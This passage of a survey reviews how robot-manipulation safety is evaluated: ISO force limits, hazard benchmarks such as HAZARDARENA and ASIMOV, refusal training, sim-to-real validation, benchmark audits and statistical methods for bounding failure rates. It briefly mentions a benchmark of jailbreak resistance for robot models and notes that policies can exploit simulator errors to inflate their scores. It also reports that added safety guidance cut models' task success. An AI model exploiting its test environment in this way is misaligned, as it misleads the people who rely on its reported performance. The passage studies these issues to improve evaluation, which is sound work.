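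The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates much of this material. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the layout of the cell. The new edition refers to collaborative *applications* instead of collaborative robots, because an arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a knife. It also specifies how reliable protective functions, such as stopping, must be. Performance level d, a common requirement in this field, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

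Robot-learning papers that use a force limit usually give a single number, often chosen to protect an object or the robot. Farid and colleagues, for example, used a limit of 20 newtons on a mug. Readers can't compare such a number with the ISO limits unless the paper also states the contact area, the body part at risk, and whether the robot could trap that body part. Even 20 newtons exceeds the breastbone's pressure limit if it acts on a tenth of a square centimetre.

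The ISO limits also have gaps, because they are meant for adults at work, not young children at home. Personal-care robots fall under a different standard, ISO 13482. Tsai and colleagues note that it covers hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property.

### Counting collisions and slips

A simulator can record every contact, which allows much finer measurements. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) tested policies for two-armed robots on eight simulated tasks, such as packing a box and turning a valve. Besides success, it recorded five measures of "safety/stability". Two measure jerk, or how abruptly acceleration changes, at the joints and at the grippers. The other three count collisions between parts of the robot, collisions with the surroundings, and slips, in which the gripper unintentionally loses its hold on an object.

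These measures show differences between policies that success rates do not. In a block-stacking task, GR00T succeeded in 4% of episodes and Diffusion Policy in 6%, but GR00T averaged 23.6 self-collisions per episode and Diffusion Policy 2.0. Across all tasks, the policy with the highest success rate was best on only a third of the other measures.

Still, none of the five is a direct count of harm. Wang and colleagues compared the policies with people operating the robot remotely, who caused almost no self-collisions or slips. Yet in every task, a policy called ACT moved its grippers with less jerk than the people did. In the valve task, even successful human demonstrations averaged 6.4 collisions with the surroundings, so many of these contacts were presumably harmless. GR00T never let a cube slip in a handover task, but it completed only 1% of the task on average, so it probably seldom held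 one.

Counts per episode can also mislead when episodes differ in length. In the block-stacking task, the policy π0.5 hit its surroundings 2.16 times per episode, nine times the human operators' count. But its episodes lasted more than eight times as many control steps, so the rates per step were almost the same.

### When the instruction is the hazard

If a robot is told to push a fork into a power strip and fails, it may have recognised the danger or missed the slot. *HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by giving each hazardous task a harmless twin that requires the same skill in the same kind of scene and differs only in the objects and the instruction. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank either on a tray or on a cooktop. The benchmark contains 51 risk scenarios covering seven kinds of hazard, including fire, chemicals and loss of privacy.

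A simulated run can pass through three stages:

- **Attempt:** the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object.
- **Commit:** the gripper or the object it is moving reaches a position from which the hazard is imminent, such as the space around a socket.
- **Success:** the robot completes the task, which in the hazardous twin means completing the hazard.

A robot that carries a fork to an electrical socket and drops it there has committed to the harmful task without completing it. A plain success rate would count this run the same as a refusal.

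Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language-action models on 1,000 demonstrations of harmless tasks. They then tested each model on ten pairs of twins, with 150 planned runs of each twin. The table gives averages over the ten pairs.

| Model | Harmless task completed | Hazard attempted | Hazard committed | Hazard completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 43% | 13% | 6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 70% | 44% | 22% |
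| NORA | 28% | 69% | 50% | 23% |
| π0 | 36% | 80% | 61% | 33% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed a fifth as many hazardous tasks as π0, but it also completed only a fifth as many harmless ones. All four models completed the hazardous tasks 82% to 91% as often as the harmless ones, so nearly all of the apparent difference in safety between them is a difference in skill. As training went on, the models completed more tasks of both kinds, although they had never been shown a hazardous instruction.

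The rates exclude runs that timed out or failed to start. A policy that refuses by standing still will also run out of time, so the exclusion could matter a great deal if those runs count as timeouts.

Even if nobody had taught these models to refuse, they build on vision-language models, whose training covers far more than robot movements and might be expected to include the danger of putting a fork in a socket. Chen and colleagues found that a separate vision-language model, used as a judge, flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their test. They suggest that the robot models may also contain this knowledge without it affecting their movements. However, the judge missed every property hazard, such as throwing away valuables, and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless fire-related scenes.

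Training the models to refuse worked better. The team added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot receives a hazardous instruction, approaches the objects and returns to a resting position. This cut π0's completed hazards from 33% to 4% and its commits from 61% to 6%, while its success on harmless tasks stayed at 36%. The remaining failures were mostly in twins that are hard to tell apart, such as handing a baby a safe or an unsafe object.

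The team then tested π0 on a physical Franka arm. Each of five task families had two harmless instructions and one hazardous one. The team ran each instruction 100 times under each kind of training, for a total of 3,000 trials.

| Task family | Harmless, ordinary training | Hazardous, ordinary training | Harmless, refusal training | Hazardous, refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
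| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaners | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Nobody was in danger during these trials. The baby was a soft mannequin, the power strip was disconnected from the mains, the cigarette was unlit, and a supervisor had an emergency stop within reach. A completed hazard is therefore a run that would have been dangerous with real objects.

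These samples are unusually large for physical tests. If the trials are independent, zero completions in 100 trials puts the upper bound on the true completion rate at 3.0%. That bound applies to similar scenes, since the objects' starting positions varied by only 5 cm and 15 degrees. The refusal demonstrations also came from the same kinds of twins as the tests, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar hazards.

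The hardware table counts only completed hazards. In the videos, the team also found runs where the arm began a hazardous movement and then stalled, but the results don't include how many. By the paper's own standard, a low completion rate is evidence of refusal only if such runs are also rare.

### Questions about danger

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks began as tests of judgement. Sermanet and colleagues built the first from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes. It contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. The second, introduced in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), uses realistic images and videos generated from injury reports and operating limits. Some of the videos start safe and become unsafe.

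*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, describes the three parts of the second benchmark, which test whether a model can assess the risk of injury, obey the limits of a particular robot body, and detect danger developing in a video. *ARC* reports that every major model tested violated the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to combine a robot's limits with physics and images. The models were from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones have since replaced them.

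ASIMOV-Agentic, the version released with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, is closer to testing behaviour. In Gemini Robotics 2, a reasoning model plans the task and calls a vision-language-action model to move the robot. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. A correct refusal prevents the movement from starting. But the benchmark can't measure how hard the gripper will squeeze once the reasoning model has approved a call, and *ARC* notes that the benchmark does not certify a complete system or decide what a robot may do at a particular site.

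In November 2026 Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark that tests how well a robot's model resists attempts to trick it into unsafe behaviour. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.5%.

Google DeepMind also reports physical evidence. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that the reasoning model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes only when the area is clear. They don't report the number of trials, how close the person came or how fast the robot was moving, and they refer readers to a separate safety technical report for details. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the models for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property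 damage. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, an earlier page on the Gemini Robotics 1.5 models, describes their ability to stop for people as part of ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system." A benchmark score doesn't provide a stated limit on dangerous failures, as meeting performance level d does.

Recognising a danger when asked about it is also easier than acting on it at the right moment. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) gives simulated robots instructions that would harm people, the surroundings or the robot itself. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that many of the agents perceived the hazard but did not make a safe plan. *IS-Bench* (2025) tests whether simulated household robots take precautions in time. With only a general reminder about safety, the best models took about a quarter of the precautions they needed to take in advance.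 Prompting the models to reason explicitly about safety raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share from 30.3% to 62.9%. But more safety guidance also made models worse at their tasks, and GPT-4o's success rate fell from 81.3% to 53.8%.

Popular AI reports that the physical arms in RoboHarm ran on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2. If Robocurve divided its trials evenly, one model refused one task in all 20 trials, and the three models refused only twice in the other 280, so an average refusal rate of 7% would obscure how concentrated the refusals were.

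Question-and-answer tests can cover more situations than physical tests, since no lab could stage 500,000 dangerous situations with a real robot arm. They are also good for finding hazards that a model doesn't recognise.

### When stopping causes the harm

Most safeguards for robot arms ultimately stop the arm, on the assumption that a stationary robot is safe. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Franka arm carried water. With a controller that ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. With a controller that took the liquid into account, the arm stopped in 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees.

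The gentler stop takes 0.14 seconds longer, so an arm moving at 1 m/s and slowing evenly would travel about 7 cm further. With hot coffee and a person nearby, the robot would have to start braking earlier to avoid both the collision and the spill.

Stopping other robots can also be dangerous. A drone falls if its motors stop, and a humanoid may fall over if it loses power mid-step. An arm that has trapped someone's hand against a table will keep it trapped if it holds its position. Machinery standards therefore distinguish between cutting the power at once, braking before cutting it, and stopping with the power still on. A paper that reports an "emergency stop" needs to specify which kind the robot used.

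Refusing an action can itself cause harm. When the judge in *HAZARDARENA* rejects an action, the safety layer holds the arm still and can also open the gripper. This works if the gripper is empty, but if it is holding a power bank above a hot cooktop, opening it drops the power bank onto the heat. Chen and colleagues therefore apply the layer mainly before the commit stage.

Tsai and colleagues use the term "safe noncompletion" for cases where a robot leaves a task unfinished but ends in a stable state without harm. A robot that stops a delivery while holding a full cup still has to put the cup down, even if it has received a new instruction. A test therefore has to continue after the robot stops the task, until both the robot and its load are stable.

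If the sudden halt in two of the kitchen log's seven operator stops had thrown a cup off its tray and broken it, the failure rate with all four categories would still be 24%, because those trials already count as failures. But the rate without operator stops as a category would rise from 10% to 14%.

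## What does a simulated result show about the physical robot?

A lab could run the 2,995 trials needed to support a collision rate below 1 in 1,000 much faster in a simulator than on a physical arm. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot test set-ups. On a consumer graphics card, one copy runs about seven times as fast as the physical test, which would cut the arm's 50 hours of testing to about seven. But the resulting bound applies to the simulated arm, and the physical arm may behave differently. This difference, called the sim-to-real gap, tends to be large in the situations that produce safety failures.

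### Why harm is hard to simulate

Most failures that hurt people or break things involve contact. When a gripper touches a glass, the force can rise from zero to its peak within milliseconds, and the peak depends on shapes, stiffnesses and positions that nobody has measured exactly. An error of 2 mm rarely matters when the robot picks up a can, but it can cause the robot's elbow to knock over a vase it would otherwise have missed.

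In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) checked whether simulated tests can be repeated exactly. They ran the same policy twice from the same starting state in LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, and changed only the computer's processor. The two simulations differed by a tiny amount after the first step. The camera images differed by step 54, the robot's actions by step 58 and the recorded result by step 88. Jiang and colleagues traced the growth of the error to the contact between a bowl and the table as the robot lifted the bowl. Because simulated contact is sensitive enough for rounding errors to change the result, a wrong guess about the bowl's weight can change it too.

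It is normal to guess the physical properties of simulated objects. To set the density of objects in SIMPLER, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 or searched Google for the usual density of the material, and they chose friction values in a similar way. To test how much these values mattered, they varied the mass of a drinks can from 10 to 80 grams and the friction of the gripper from 0.25 to 2. The simulator ranked six policies equally well in every combination, although changes in physical properties like these moved individual success rates by up to 15%. A shift of that size is tolerable for choosing between a good policy and a bad one, but too large for estimating a collision rate of 1%.

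Delay is easy to leave out of a simulator. If a robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s and its camera and computer take 0.1 seconds longer to respond than the simulated ones, it starts braking 20 cm closer to the wall. The same delay might not affect a slow pick-and-place task.

Sensing errors can be just as large. In SIMPLER, a policy called Octo-Base never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colours. It succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one of the arms that Li and colleagues had recoloured to match photographs, although neither the can nor the arm's movements had changed.

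People are probably the hardest thing to simulate. The simulated pedestrian who reacted to a faster car followed a formula the researchers had written. A real person may reach for a falling spoon or walk backwards while talking, and a simulator includes such behaviour only if somebody thought of it.

A policy trained in a simulator can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as navigation policies did in earlier work cited by Li and colleagues. If researchers then test the policy in the same simulator, those errors inflate its results. SIMPLER avoids this problem because the policies it tests learned from physical robots.

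### Ranking policies and counting failures

Researchers usually validate a simulator by running several policies both in simulation and on a robot, then comparing the scores. The most common measure is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. If policy i scores Sᵢ in simulation and Rᵢ on the robot, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages, then

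r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²].

Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores.

Li and colleagues point out that Pearson's correlation can be low even when a simulator ranks every policy correctly, if the relationship between simulated and physical results isn't linear. It can also swing widely when the policies are about equally good. Spearman's correlation ignores how much the misranked policies differ in performance. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 30% of physical trials. A simulator that swaps the last two makes a much more serious mistake than one that swaps the first two, but Spearman's correlation is 0.5 for both.

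They therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their physical success rates. If the order is right, the violation is zero. MMRV takes the largest violation for each policy and averages these over all N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j).

A lower MMRV is better. Swapping the first two policies in the example gives an MMRV of 0.033, and swapping the last two gives 0.30. For six policies on three kinds of task, SIMPLER averaged an MMRV of 0.056 and a Pearson correlation of 0.92.

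The two correlations and the MMRV suit a lab that wants to pick the best policy, which is what Li and colleagues designed SIMPLER for. They state that they were not trying to reproduce a policy's exact behaviour or replace physical tests. A safety claim needs an accurate failure rate, and none of the three measures tests whether the simulated rate is accurate. If three arms collide in 1%, 2% and 4% of physical trials and in 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.04% of simulated ones, both correlations are 1 and the MMRV is 0. Those are perfect scores, although every simulated rate is 100 times too low.

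MMRV also becomes less informative when all the failure rates are low. A simulator that ranked these three arms in reverse order would have an MMRV of 0.027, which is better than SIMPLER's, but its negative correlations would reveal the error.

SIMPLER's results on opening and closing drawers show how far rates can differ. The table converts the success rates to failure rates. A failure means only that the robot did not complete the task.

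| Policy | Opening, physical | Opening, simulated | Closing, physical | Closing, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 18.5% | 39.9% | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| RT-1, 15% of training | 29.6% | 53.7% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| RT-1-X | 48.1% | 70.4% | 25.9% | 10.9% |
| RT-2-X | 66.7% | 84.3% | 37.0% | 65.7% |
| Octo-Base | 85.2% | 99.1% | 48.1% | 55.6% |

For opening drawers, the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the robot, but the best one failed more than twice as often in simulation. Each physical figure comes from only 27 trials, so chance could explain part of any one difference, but all five failure rates were higher in simulation, by 14 to 24 percentage points. For closing drawers, the simulated failure rate was too high for four policies but less than half the physical rate for RT-1-X, so multiplying all the simulated rates by the same factor wouldn't correct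 them.

A sixth policy, an RT-1 model from the beginning of its training, got only two physical trials on the drawers before the operators stopped because they thought it might damage the robot. Li and colleagues recorded its physical success rate as zero. In simulation, it ran all its trials and closed the drawer in 27.8% of them. The simulated score correctly indicated that the policy was poor, but the paper mentions the danger to the robot only in a footnote about the physical test.

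A later comparison, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), found weaker agreement. It tested five newer policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 physical trials. The tests changed the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object.

| Simulator | Average Spearman correlation | Average Pearson correlation | Average MMRV |
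|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 |

The drop for SIMPLER shows that a validation result may not carry over to new policies. The original result could still be right, because the policies, the robot and the tasks were all different. The physical rankings are also uncertain, since they rest on five trials per policy, task and type of change, and a random ordering of five policies would reach a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. The paper warns against reading its results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

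Its more useful idea for safety is to check whether policies fail for the same reasons in simulation as on the robot. On the physical robot, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, followed by changes in layout. REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, layout changes reduced performance far more than unfamiliar objects did, so a lab relying on it might have worked on the wrong problem. SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects.

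Adapting the policies to REALM with a few simulated demonstrations raised its average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the pattern of weaknesses matched reality less well than with no adaptation, possibly because the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks.

Researchers still use the same three measures. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well robots learn from human demonstrations, calculates both correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. Pooling tasks this way can make a simulator look better than it is, because a simulator that separates easy tasks from hard ones can score well even if it ranks the methods badly within each task. *H2RBench* therefore also reports MMRV, which it calculates separately for each task.

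### The 2026 benchmark audit

Many papers report simulated scores with no physical comparison. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers that reported results on LIBERO in March 2026 alone. They audited the five most widely reported manipulation benchmarks, including LIBERO and SimplerEnv (another name for SIMPLER), to find out whether a high score is evidence of general skill at handling objects. They looked for four problems and designed a diagnostic for each.

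The first diagnostic checks for shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues built a deliberately simple policy, or probe, with 90 million parameters. It had an image encoder and a small network that produced actions, but no large-scale training on robot data. On LIBERO, it received a number for each task instead of the written instruction, which works because LIBERO uses a fixed list of instructions. It still came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of LIBERO's four suites, and within 6.4 points on the fourth. A policy can therefore get a high LIBERO score without understanding language.

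The second diagnostic concerns statistical significance. Papers usually publish only an average score, so Jiang and colleagues worked out what can be concluded from averages alone. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 485 of 500 runs and a new one in 490 runs from the same starting states. If the new policy fails only where the old one also failed, the results differ in five runs, all in favour of the new policy, and the improvement is significant at the 5% level. If the two policies never fail in the same run, the new one does better in 15 runs and worse in 10, which could easily be chance. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the averages. Jiang and colleagues therefore called a gain provably significant only if every set of individual results consistent with the published averages would pass the test. On LIBERO, 19.8% of the claimed records met this standard.

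| Benchmark | Probe's score | Best reported score | Claimed records that are provably significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, average of four suites | 97.6% | 99.5% | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 0% | 97.9% | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, standard scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% | 73.7% |

The third diagnostic checks whether policies have adapted to a narrow test. In CALVIN, the robot receives five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. During training, the blocks on the table can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always puts them in the same places. Jiang and colleagues moved the blocks to other positions from the training range and changed nothing else. The score of X-VLA, the best policy they tested, fell from 4.17 to 3.14 out of 5, and the share of runs in which it completed all five instructions fell from 70.9% to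 45.9%. The scores of two older policies fell by 0.75 and 0.50. Unfamiliar positions can't explain these drops, since the policies were trained on the same range. Drawing new test cases by the official procedure, with the block positions still fixed, changed the scores by at most 0.11.

The fourth diagnostic concerns the source of the training data. SimplerEnv's rules allow any training data, though a high score seems impressive because policies normally learn from physical robots and then have to work in simulation. Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 demonstrations for each of four tasks inside the simulator, right next to the official test positions. Small policies trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 91 of 96 test runs. X-VLA, which is about 40 times as large as each of them and was trained on broad data, had succeeded in 92.

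A gain that is not provably significant may still be real, and in many cases researchers could settle the question by publishing the individual results. The shares are higher on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 partly because fewer papers report results there, which makes the gaps between successive records larger. The probe's success does not mean that other policies with high LIBERO scores lack general skill. Its scores are also somewhat inflated, because Jiang and colleagues used the test itself to pick the best versions. Those versions averaged 97.6% on LIBERO, compared with 95.1% for the final ones.

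The audit is also about capability, not safety, but safety tests could have the same problem as CALVIN's fixed blocks. If a lab measures a simulated collision rate with every obstacle in its official place, it has measured the rate only for that layout, and the policy may have had plenty of opportunity to adapt to it.

### Correcting a simulator with physical trials

Instead of deciding whether to trust a simulator, a lab can measure its errors on a small number of physical trials and correct for them. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, show how to do this with a method called SureSim. It relies on prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. For an arm that might collide, the steps are as follows:

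1. The lab defines the range of scenes it cares about and draws a large number of them at random, say 1,050.
2. It builds a simulated copy of every scene and runs the policy in each copy.
3. It picks 50 of the scenes at random, sets them up physically and runs the real arm.
4. In each of these 50 scenes, it subtracts the simulated result from the physical one. The average difference is the correction.
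5. It adds the correction to the simulated average over all 1,050 scenes.
6. It calculates a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both parts.

If Yᵢ is the physical result in scene i, fᵢ is the simulated result, n is the number of paired scenes and N is the number of additional simulated ones, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ(Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σfᵢ,

where the first sum covers the n paired scenes and the second covers all n + N.

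Suppose the arm collides in 5% of all the simulated scenes. In the 50 paired scenes, it collides twice in simulation (4%) and five times physically (10%). Adding the difference of 6 percentage points to the 5% gives an estimated physical collision rate of 11%. This estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is very inaccurate, because the paired trials measure its bias. The confidence interval is also valid if the scenes are independent random draws from the range the lab cares about.

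A bad simulator makes the interval wider, however. With plenty of simulated runs, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, so simulation saves physical trials only if

Var(Y − f) < Var(Y),

meaning that the difference between physical and simulated results varies less than the physical results do. Since Var(Y − f) equals Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2Cov(Y, f), the covariance between the two must be more than half the variance of the simulated results. If physical and simulated results vary by the same amount, their correlation has to be above 0.5. This is a correlation across *scenes* for a single policy, which is harder to achieve than a correlation across policies.

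Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a Franka arm that picked up and placed about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, and each experiment used 60 paired evaluations.

| Policy | Average physical score | Correlation across scenes | Variance of physical scores | Variance of the differences | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
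| Diffusion policy trained on one object | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

To get correlations this high, the team matched the random seeds of the physical and simulated policies and averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions. Even so, 700 additional simulated evaluations narrowed the diffusion policy's confidence interval only from 0.187 to 0.16.

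The experiments also only approximate the random draws the theorem requires. Most of the simulated objects came from a separate online collection, because no large set of physical objects with matching 3D models exists. In the second experiment, π0's simulated score averaged 0.82 on the paired objects but 0.77 on the additional ones. The formula therefore gives an estimate of about 0.78, although the physical average was 0.83. Which figure is better depends on which collection more closely resembles the objects the robot will handle, and the confidence interval doesn't measure that resemblance.

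The last row of the table matters most for safety. When a policy nearly always succeeds, a simulator helps only if it predicts *which* scenes cause the rare failures. If collisions are rare, the condition above requires more than half of the simulated collisions to happen in scenes where the physical arm also collides. A simulator with the right collision rate but collisions in the wrong scenes would roughly double the variance, so the lab would do better to ignore the simulator.

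Some physical collisions may have causes that the simulator leaves out, such as a wet glass slipping. The lab can find these collisions only in physical trials, so the zero-failure formula still applies to them. If none occurs in 300 paired trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on their rate is 1%, even after a million simulated runs.

### Approving a policy before it runs

Physical trials of a new policy can be dangerous. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) propose a test called Dejavu that avoids them. It applies when a robot already runs a safe policy, called the baseline, and a lab wants to replace it with a candidate trained in simulation. The test uses only records of the baseline running.

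The method works because both policies choose their actions partly at random, with known probabilities. Suppose the baseline brakes late in 20% of runs, the candidate would do so in 40%, and each late stop carries a penalty of 1. Each late stop in the baseline's records then counts double, because the candidate is twice as likely to brake late. The baseline's average penalty is 0.2, and the estimate for the candidate is 0.4, even though the candidate has never controlled the robot.

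A real run involves many decisions, so the method multiplies the probability ratios of all the actions up to a given moment and weights the cost at that moment by the product. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected cost and approves the candidate if the bound is below the limit. The bound stays valid no matter how often the lab checks it, so the lab can keep collecting data from the baseline until the candidate passes or the data budget runs out.

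A lab that tests many candidates will eventually approve a bad one by chance, unless each test gets a smaller share of the permitted risk. In the simplest version, the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. With a total risk of 5%, the first test can have at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly approving a candidate, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. If the initial policy is safe, the chance that the lab ever deploys an unsafe one is then at most 5%. Dejavu uses the permitted risk more efficiently by adding a successful test's share to the next test's.

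This guarantee does not depend on the simulator's accuracy, because the simulator only produces candidates and plays no part in testing them. A poor simulator produces candidates that need more data to pass or never pass. The guarantee therefore has a big advantage over arguments that a simulator is realistic enough, but it has its own conditions.

The candidate must behave much like the baseline. If the candidate is just 10% more likely than the baseline to take each of 100 actions in a row, the product of the ratios is almost 14,000, and a single run can dominate the estimate. The theorem assumes a known upper limit on this product. The software cuts off anything above the limit, which can make the estimated cost too low and the candidate look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess provide a check that can detect this, and they suggest training candidates with a penalty for moving away from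 the baseline. The lab must also test the candidate on records that were not used to train or choose it.

The guarantee limits only *expected* cost, so individual runs can still go badly, and it covers only the conditions in which the baseline collected its records. Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three sim-to-real benchmarks with deliberately miscalibrated simulators.

### Predicting what will break a policy

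A simulator can help find weaknesses even if its failure rates are wrong. To test whether Octo-Base's sensitivity to the colour of the simulated arm was a quirk of SIMPLER, Li and colleagues wrapped the physical arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's success rate at picking up the can fell from 29.3% to zero. The success rate of RT-1-X, which had been less sensitive to arm colour in simulation, fell from 76% to 52%.

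*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find such weaknesses without a physics simulator. Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. The software uses a generative model to edit camera images from normal operation, for example by changing the lighting or adding clutter. A detector built for the particular policy then measures how unusual the edited images are for it, and the software uses this measurement to predict the policy's success rate under each change. In more than 500 physical trials under twelve altered conditions, the actual success rates differed from the predictions by just under 19 percentage points on average. Badithela and colleagues describe the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of conditions as strong.

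With an error that large, the predictions can't be used as failure rates, but a lab can still use them to decide which conditions to test first. In the same study, collecting new training data under the conditions with the worst predicted performance improved the policies' performance two- to sevenfold. Because the method works by editing photographs, it can only find problems caused by visible changes, such as a darker kitchen, and not those caused by a heavier pan or a more slippery floor.

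## What do recent safety papers report when read side by side?

An abstract usually states its safety claim in a sentence or two. The claim's strength depends on details in the methods, results and appendices, and these details vary widely across seven papers from 2025 and 2026.

Four of the papers are about robots that could do damage while they learn by reinforcement learning. In *SEVI*, an arm learns to insert a USB plug, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the next action looks risky or unfamiliar. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement to reduce falls in simulated walking robots. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about the cost a robot incurs while it learns, and tests its method on a remote-controlled race car that has to drive around tyres. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*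 also combines a theorem about cost with tests on a race car.

The other three papers start from human demonstrations. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter that slows or stops an arm along its planned path when a person comes close. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) collects more varied demonstrations so that a vision-language-action model can still finish its task after a filter has pushed it off course. In *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a wheeled robot with arms imitates a person from a single video, checking each action for danger before trying it.

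This selection deliberately covers different methods, so it can't show how common any reporting habit is in the field.

| Paper | Safety claim in the abstract | Evidence of safety | What the claim depends on | Failure event | Physical tests | Simulated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SEVI* | Fewest unsafe events of the methods compared | Empirical | A learned risk estimate and a working recovery policy | Entering a forbidden region or pressing too hard | 3 three-hour training sessions per method, then 50 trials of each final policy | 2 tasks, 5 training runs each |
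| Daneshmand and colleagues | 21 to 255 times fewer training falls than a standard method | Empirical | A recovery controller that already exists | A fall | None | 3 robots, 10 training runs each |
| *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Safe throughout learning, with high probability | Statistical for the version in the theorem, empirical for the version on the car | A known limit on the initial model's error | Expected cost above a limit | 3 training runs | 2 main tasks, 5 training runs each |
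| Wendl and colleagues | "Guarantees safety throughout learning" | Statistical for the version in the theorem, empirical for the version on the car | A starting policy that is already safe | Expected cost above a limit | 5 training runs | 5 main tasks, 5 training runs each |
| Römer and colleagues | "Formal safety guarantees" | Formal and empirical | Limits on sensing and tracking errors and on how fast people move | Breach of a computed constraint | 30 trials per condition | 3 tasks, 100 trials each |
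| Huang and colleagues | "Maintains safety" | Empirical | A camera that locates the obstacle correctly | A collision | 20 trials per condition | None |
| Bahety and colleagues | Robots learn tasks "safely and efficiently" | Empirical | Simulated training scenes that resemble the real ones | An action that a human monitor flags as unsafe | 5 trials on each of 7 tasks | Only for training |

### Four units of failure

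The failure event, the competing methods and the number of tasks are easy to find in all seven papers, but failure rates are much harder to compare. The four papers with tests on physical arms use four different units: failures per three-hour session in *SEVI*, per action for Bahety and colleagues, per time step for Römer and colleagues, and per trial for Huang and colleagues.

The choice of unit can make the same behaviour look safe or dangerous. Bahety and colleagues trained a set of risk predictors in simulation, each for one kind of failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a dropped object. The robot tries small variations of a person's movements and picks the action with the lowest predicted risk. If every option looks too risky, it undoes its last step. With these checks, 0.6% of its actions were unsafe, compared with 14.2% when it explored without them. The paper understates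 this result by calling it a 13.6% reduction. It is a drop of 13.6 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 96%.

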